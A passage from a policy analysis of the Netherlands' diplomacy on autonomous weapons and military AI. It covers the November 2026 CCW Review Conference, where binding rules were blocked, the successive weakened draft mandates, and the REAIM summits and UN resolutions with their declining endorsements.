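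Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore wrote a neutral paper on the options, which left out every route outside the CCW. Belgium then joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing a new protocol. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports binding rules. The Netherlands sponsored neither document.

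On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Six days later, 163 countries voted at the UN in New York for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The vote showed broad political support, but UN resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

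Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned on 12 November that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. By then, diplomats expected a procedural fight. On the eve of the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia was likely to object to observers speaking. The objection could prevent the EU, an observer that had spoken for the Netherlands in September, from speaking.

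### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November, the conference's opening day. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Delegates continued informally to get around the Russian veto, and Russia kept out observers, including the EU, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR.

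Support for a treaty nevertheless grew. At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A dozen states wanted to finish within a year. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control.

The text became weaker as the week went on. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the successive drafts:

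| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main parts in square brackets, the sign for disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
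| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

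Before the last two drafts, supporters of a treaty made their largest concession by giving up the word "protocol", so the mandate no longer guaranteed binding rules. Russia still rejected the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's full title begins with almost the same words. This was a substantial loss for the Netherlands because the phrase summarises the two-tier approach.

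Negotiators announced the agreement at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. A group of experts will develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and report back in 2028. The states may still decide to make the instrument a binding protocol, but any of them can block that.

Russia was the most visible opponent of binding rules, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted them. The Netherlands' neighbours took different positions. France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, Germany proposed an "international instrument", and Belgium was among the sponsors of the protocol. A Brazilian diplomat said the states in favour of rules had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

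Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result of the talks a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported an objection from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, that states had settled for more talk while the weapons were already enabling atrocities. In the Netherlands, Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026) reported criticism from Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, that delay endangers civilians.

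The outcome is also relevant to the dispute between Kamp and Van Ginneken over whether definitions had to come before treaty talks. By November 2026 the states had a common description of the weapons, but the opponents of binding rules still refused to negotiate. Disagreement over terms had been an obstacle, but some major powers' unwillingness to accept new limits was a greater one.

### Talks outside the CCW

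Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to work elsewhere. In September, Palestine had suggested an intermediate step. If the Review Conference refused to open negotiations, the parties could convene a special conference on autonomous weapons under Article 8 of the CCW itself. Russia has called talks in other forums counterproductive.

The Dutch government does not appear to have said publicly how it judges the outcome, or whether it would now support negotiations outside the CCW. Its reasoning from 2022 suggests it would keep negotiating within the CCW. Dutch ministers wanted every state that develops autonomous weapons to take part in the ban, and nothing in November made Russia or the United States more likely to join a separate treaty.

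The case for the CCW rested partly on the hope that the major powers would accept rules there. They have kept the right to refuse any binding result in 2028, so waiting could leave the Netherlands without a treaty. A treaty among willing states would at least set a common standard for its members, which others could adopt later. But it would also commit the Dutch armed forces to limits that some of their closest allies reject, which could complicate joint operations and weapons development.

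The Netherlands could negotiate such a treaty with willing states while continuing the CCW talks in Geneva. Norway told the preparatory committee that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions complement the convention's work. Russia, however, might use the separate negotiations as a reason to obstruct the Geneva talks.

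## The REAIM summits on military AI

The Geneva talks concern only weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Since February 2023, the Dutch government has pursued a second diplomatic track, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), to cover the many other military uses of artificial intelligence.

### Why the Netherlands opened a second track

Defence minister Brekelmans and foreign minister Van Weel explained the reasoning in a letter to parliament of 15 December 2025 (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2025). They named intelligence processing, decision support and equipment maintenance as military uses of AI. They did not want the Netherlands to fall behind in a field where the United States and China were investing heavily, but they saw risks to human judgement and to compliance with the law of armed conflict.

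Some of these uses directly support attacks. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reported that American forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Software that suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon if people decide on each attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover it, even if those people approved its suggestions within seconds.

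Until 2023, diplomats mostly discussed military AI as a question of autonomous weapons, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The Dutch wanted to widen the discussion, bring in companies and researchers, and give states new momentum towards shared norms, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

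In a 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government presented the first summit as carrying out parliament's April 2019 motion for binding rules on new weapons. The summit produced no binding commitments, so it was a modest response to the motion.

### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries held the summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people attended, including 80 government delegations. The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. In a January letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government had set out three themes: the technical characteristics of AI, its responsible use by armed forces, and ways to govern it. Companies could show their products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023).

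The outcome document was a Call to Action of 25 points, REAIM (2023). Most of the points record shared views. The endorsing states recognised, for example, that adopting AI too late may bring a military disadvantage and that adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm. They also undertook to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. The requests to states were general:

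- develop national frameworks, strategies and principles for responsible military AI;
- share good practices and lessons learned;
- build knowledge through research and training, and involve companies, academics and civil society.

The Call to Action has no deadlines and no procedure for checking what states do. It does not mention autonomous weapons, a ban or a treaty.

Counts of the endorsements vary. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states a month later, the Dutch government wrote of almost 60, and the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* put the figure at more than 60. The endorsers included the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Courthouse News reported that some 20 attending countries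 had not signed by the end of the summit.

### The American declaration and the Global Commission

On the second day, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Unlike the Call to Action, it dealt directly with autonomous weapons. According to Reuters' *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, the United States wanted "appropriate levels of human judgment" in AI weapon systems, in line with guidelines its defence department had updated the month before. Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate". China's representative, Jian Tan, urged states to work through the United Nations and oppose the pursuit of military hegemony through AI.

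The Dutch defence ministry joined the declaration, and Brekelmans and Van Weel still listed it in December 2025 as a way to exchange knowledge with allies. The initiative depended on the United States, however, and Just Security reported that Washington had suspended its work on the declaration by July 2026 despite considerable support from like-minded states.

The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission on military AI at the summit. Its independent members were to clarify what "military AI" covers and how states could govern it. The Dutch research institute HCSS served as the commission's secretariat. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, and Prime Minister Dick Schoof announced it at a Security Council debate chaired by South Korea, according to HCSS (2025).

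RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, lists the report's five core recommendations:

1. base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law;
2. adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life;
3. conclude a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons;
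4. establish a permanent forum for dialogue;
5. create a central network of experts to spread knowledge.

The commission went further than the states that had asked for its advice, because it wanted binding law on at least one use of AI.

### Seoul and A Coruña

South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, with the Netherlands as co-host. Sixty-one countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed its Blueprint for Action. According to the Dutch ministers, the blueprint mainly covers explainable, traceable and reliable AI, human involvement in the use of autonomous functions, and data management. These subjects were closer to the concerns of the Geneva talks than anything in the Call to Action, but neither document was binding.

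The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Some Dutch papers suggest an earlier date, including the government's answer to parliament of 19 May 2026 (Tweede Kamer, 2026), which lists the three summits under 2023, 2024 and 2025. The organisers had planned the third summit for September 2025 but postponed it, which probably explains the mistake.

Its outcome document, Pathways to Action, REAIM (2026), is more practical than the Call to Action. The endorsing states encouraged one another to:

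- conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, consistent with their international obligations;
- test systems for defined uses, and update risk assessments as the systems change;
- keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents;
- appoint a national official for responsible military AI;
- consider crisis-communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation.

They also agreed that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". This applies to targeting software such as Maven, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover. According to RSIS, the document reflects the first two of the Global Commission's core recommendations but omits the other three, including the one on nuclear weapons.

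Support fell sharply:

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsing states | 57 a month later | 61 | 35 at the summit, 45 later |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, while the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45 endorsing countries. Brekelmans (2026), in *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, told the summit that REAIM was "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay", a claim supported by the attendance but not by the number of endorsements.

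RSIS attributed part of the decline to the delay and to worsening relations between the United States and Europe, for instance over Greenland. The more specific text may also have discouraged some governments. Despite the decline, Kenya announced in June 2026 that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

### The resolutions at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken military AI to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Their first resolution, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

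Only 31 member states sent their views, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments had less developed positions on the wider subject of military AI. In the resulting report of June 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a dedicated process open to all states. The report also recorded the worry that initiatives outside the UN, including REAIM, could fragment the discussion.

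The second resolution provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States and Russia voted against it, while China voted in favour. Voting for three days of talks requires little of a government, so the large majority is weaker evidence of commitment than the 45 endorsements in Spain.

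The Geneva talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. Klare reported that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but reached no consensus. Russia called REAIM "destructive", an attempt by a small group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest. Its complaint about exclusion has some basis, since REAIM's hosts had deliberately left it out, but Russia also opposed any binding measures in Geneva, where it was included.

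On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a third resolution on military AI, with 171 states in support. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reported that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. That month the UN's disarmament research institute also announced another forum, which would bring together governments, companies and academics, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Just Security had warned in July that states of all sizes already struggled to take part properly in so many processes.

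### Criticism of voluntary commitments

Campaigners objected from the start that the summits produced no rules. Stop Killer Robots told Gizmodo that the Call to Action offered a "vague and incorrect vision" of military AI. The Australian group Safe Ground pointed out that it did not mention autonomous weapons (Gizmodo, *Australian rights group calls the summit a ‘missed opportunity’*, 2023). Before the third summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that neither earlier outcome document contained binding rules or recommended new legal safeguards, and correctly expected the third to do no better.

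RSIS (2023) criticised states for drafting the Call to Action without the companies, academics and campaigners they had invited to the summit. Their exclusion weakened REAIM's claim to be different from ordinary diplomacy.

The American declaration also raised concern that governments might offer voluntary pledges in place of a treaty. Human Rights Watch told the United States to start negotiating binding law rather than "tinker with political declarations". Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the commitments among the weakest any state had proposed in the UN discussions.

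Later events only partly support this concern. The United States later preferred optional guidelines to a treaty, but it had resisted binding rules long before the first summit. Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons also grew over the years in which the summits were held, so REAIM evidently did not stop other governments from wanting one.

Four days after the first summit, D66 MP Alexander Hammelburg asked the Dutch government why it had not used the summit to seek a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. Hoekstra and Ollongren replied on 11 April, in Tweede Kamer (2023), that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach. They wanted to move military AI up the political agenda and improve understanding of it, which they said would contribute to stronger regulation in time. They called the Call to Action readily compatible with pursuing a ban, and listed organising REAIM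 among their efforts to reach agreements on autonomous weapons in the GGE. If they had demanded a ban, the United States would probably not have endorsed the Call to Action, and other states might also have declined.

### What reached the Geneva weapons talks

The Call to Action does not mention autonomous weapons, so it can hardly conflict with a ban on them. It is harder to establish whether REAIM helped the GGE. If it did, this should show in the wording of the Geneva texts or in the positions of the states that took part in both forums.

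The wording offers little evidence:

| Idea | REAIM documents | Geneva talks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans remain responsible for decisions | 2023 and 2026 | A guiding principle since 2019, kept in the 2026 report |
| The human involvement needed depends on the context | 2026 | A guiding principle since 2019 |
| Systems should be traceable and reliable | 2024 and 2026 | In the chair's draft of June 2026, but not in the adopted report |

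The GGE had language on responsibility and context years before REAIM did, so any borrowing was by REAIM from the GGE. Traceability is the best test of whether the summits influenced the GGE, because 61 countries, including the United States, had supported it as a principle in Seoul. Two years later, the GGE still could not keep traceability in a report that, like the Seoul document, was not binding.

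States' positions on REAIM and on a treaty do not match well either. In September 2025, 42 parties to the CCW said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Of these, 22 later endorsed Pathways to Action and 20 did not, according to a comparison of the list in Bruun and colleagues with that of the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The 20 include Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, which proposed a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2026. The United Kingdom, Japan, Turkey and South Korea endorsed Pathways to Action, although EU diplomats counted them among the countries that resisted binding rules in November 2025. The Netherlands thus disagreed about a treaty with South Korea, its closest partner in REAIM.

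The summits may have helped in unrecorded ways, for example by introducing diplomats to the engineers and officers who work with these systems. The ministers gave parliament no such example in 2023. A ministry memo of 21 April 2023 (Eerste Kamer, 2023) again described REAIM's results only as compatible with Dutch aims in the GGE. By December 2025, Brekelmans and Van Weel were calling the discussions on military AI and on autonomous weapons "separate and complementary", which is a more modest description and fits the evidence better.
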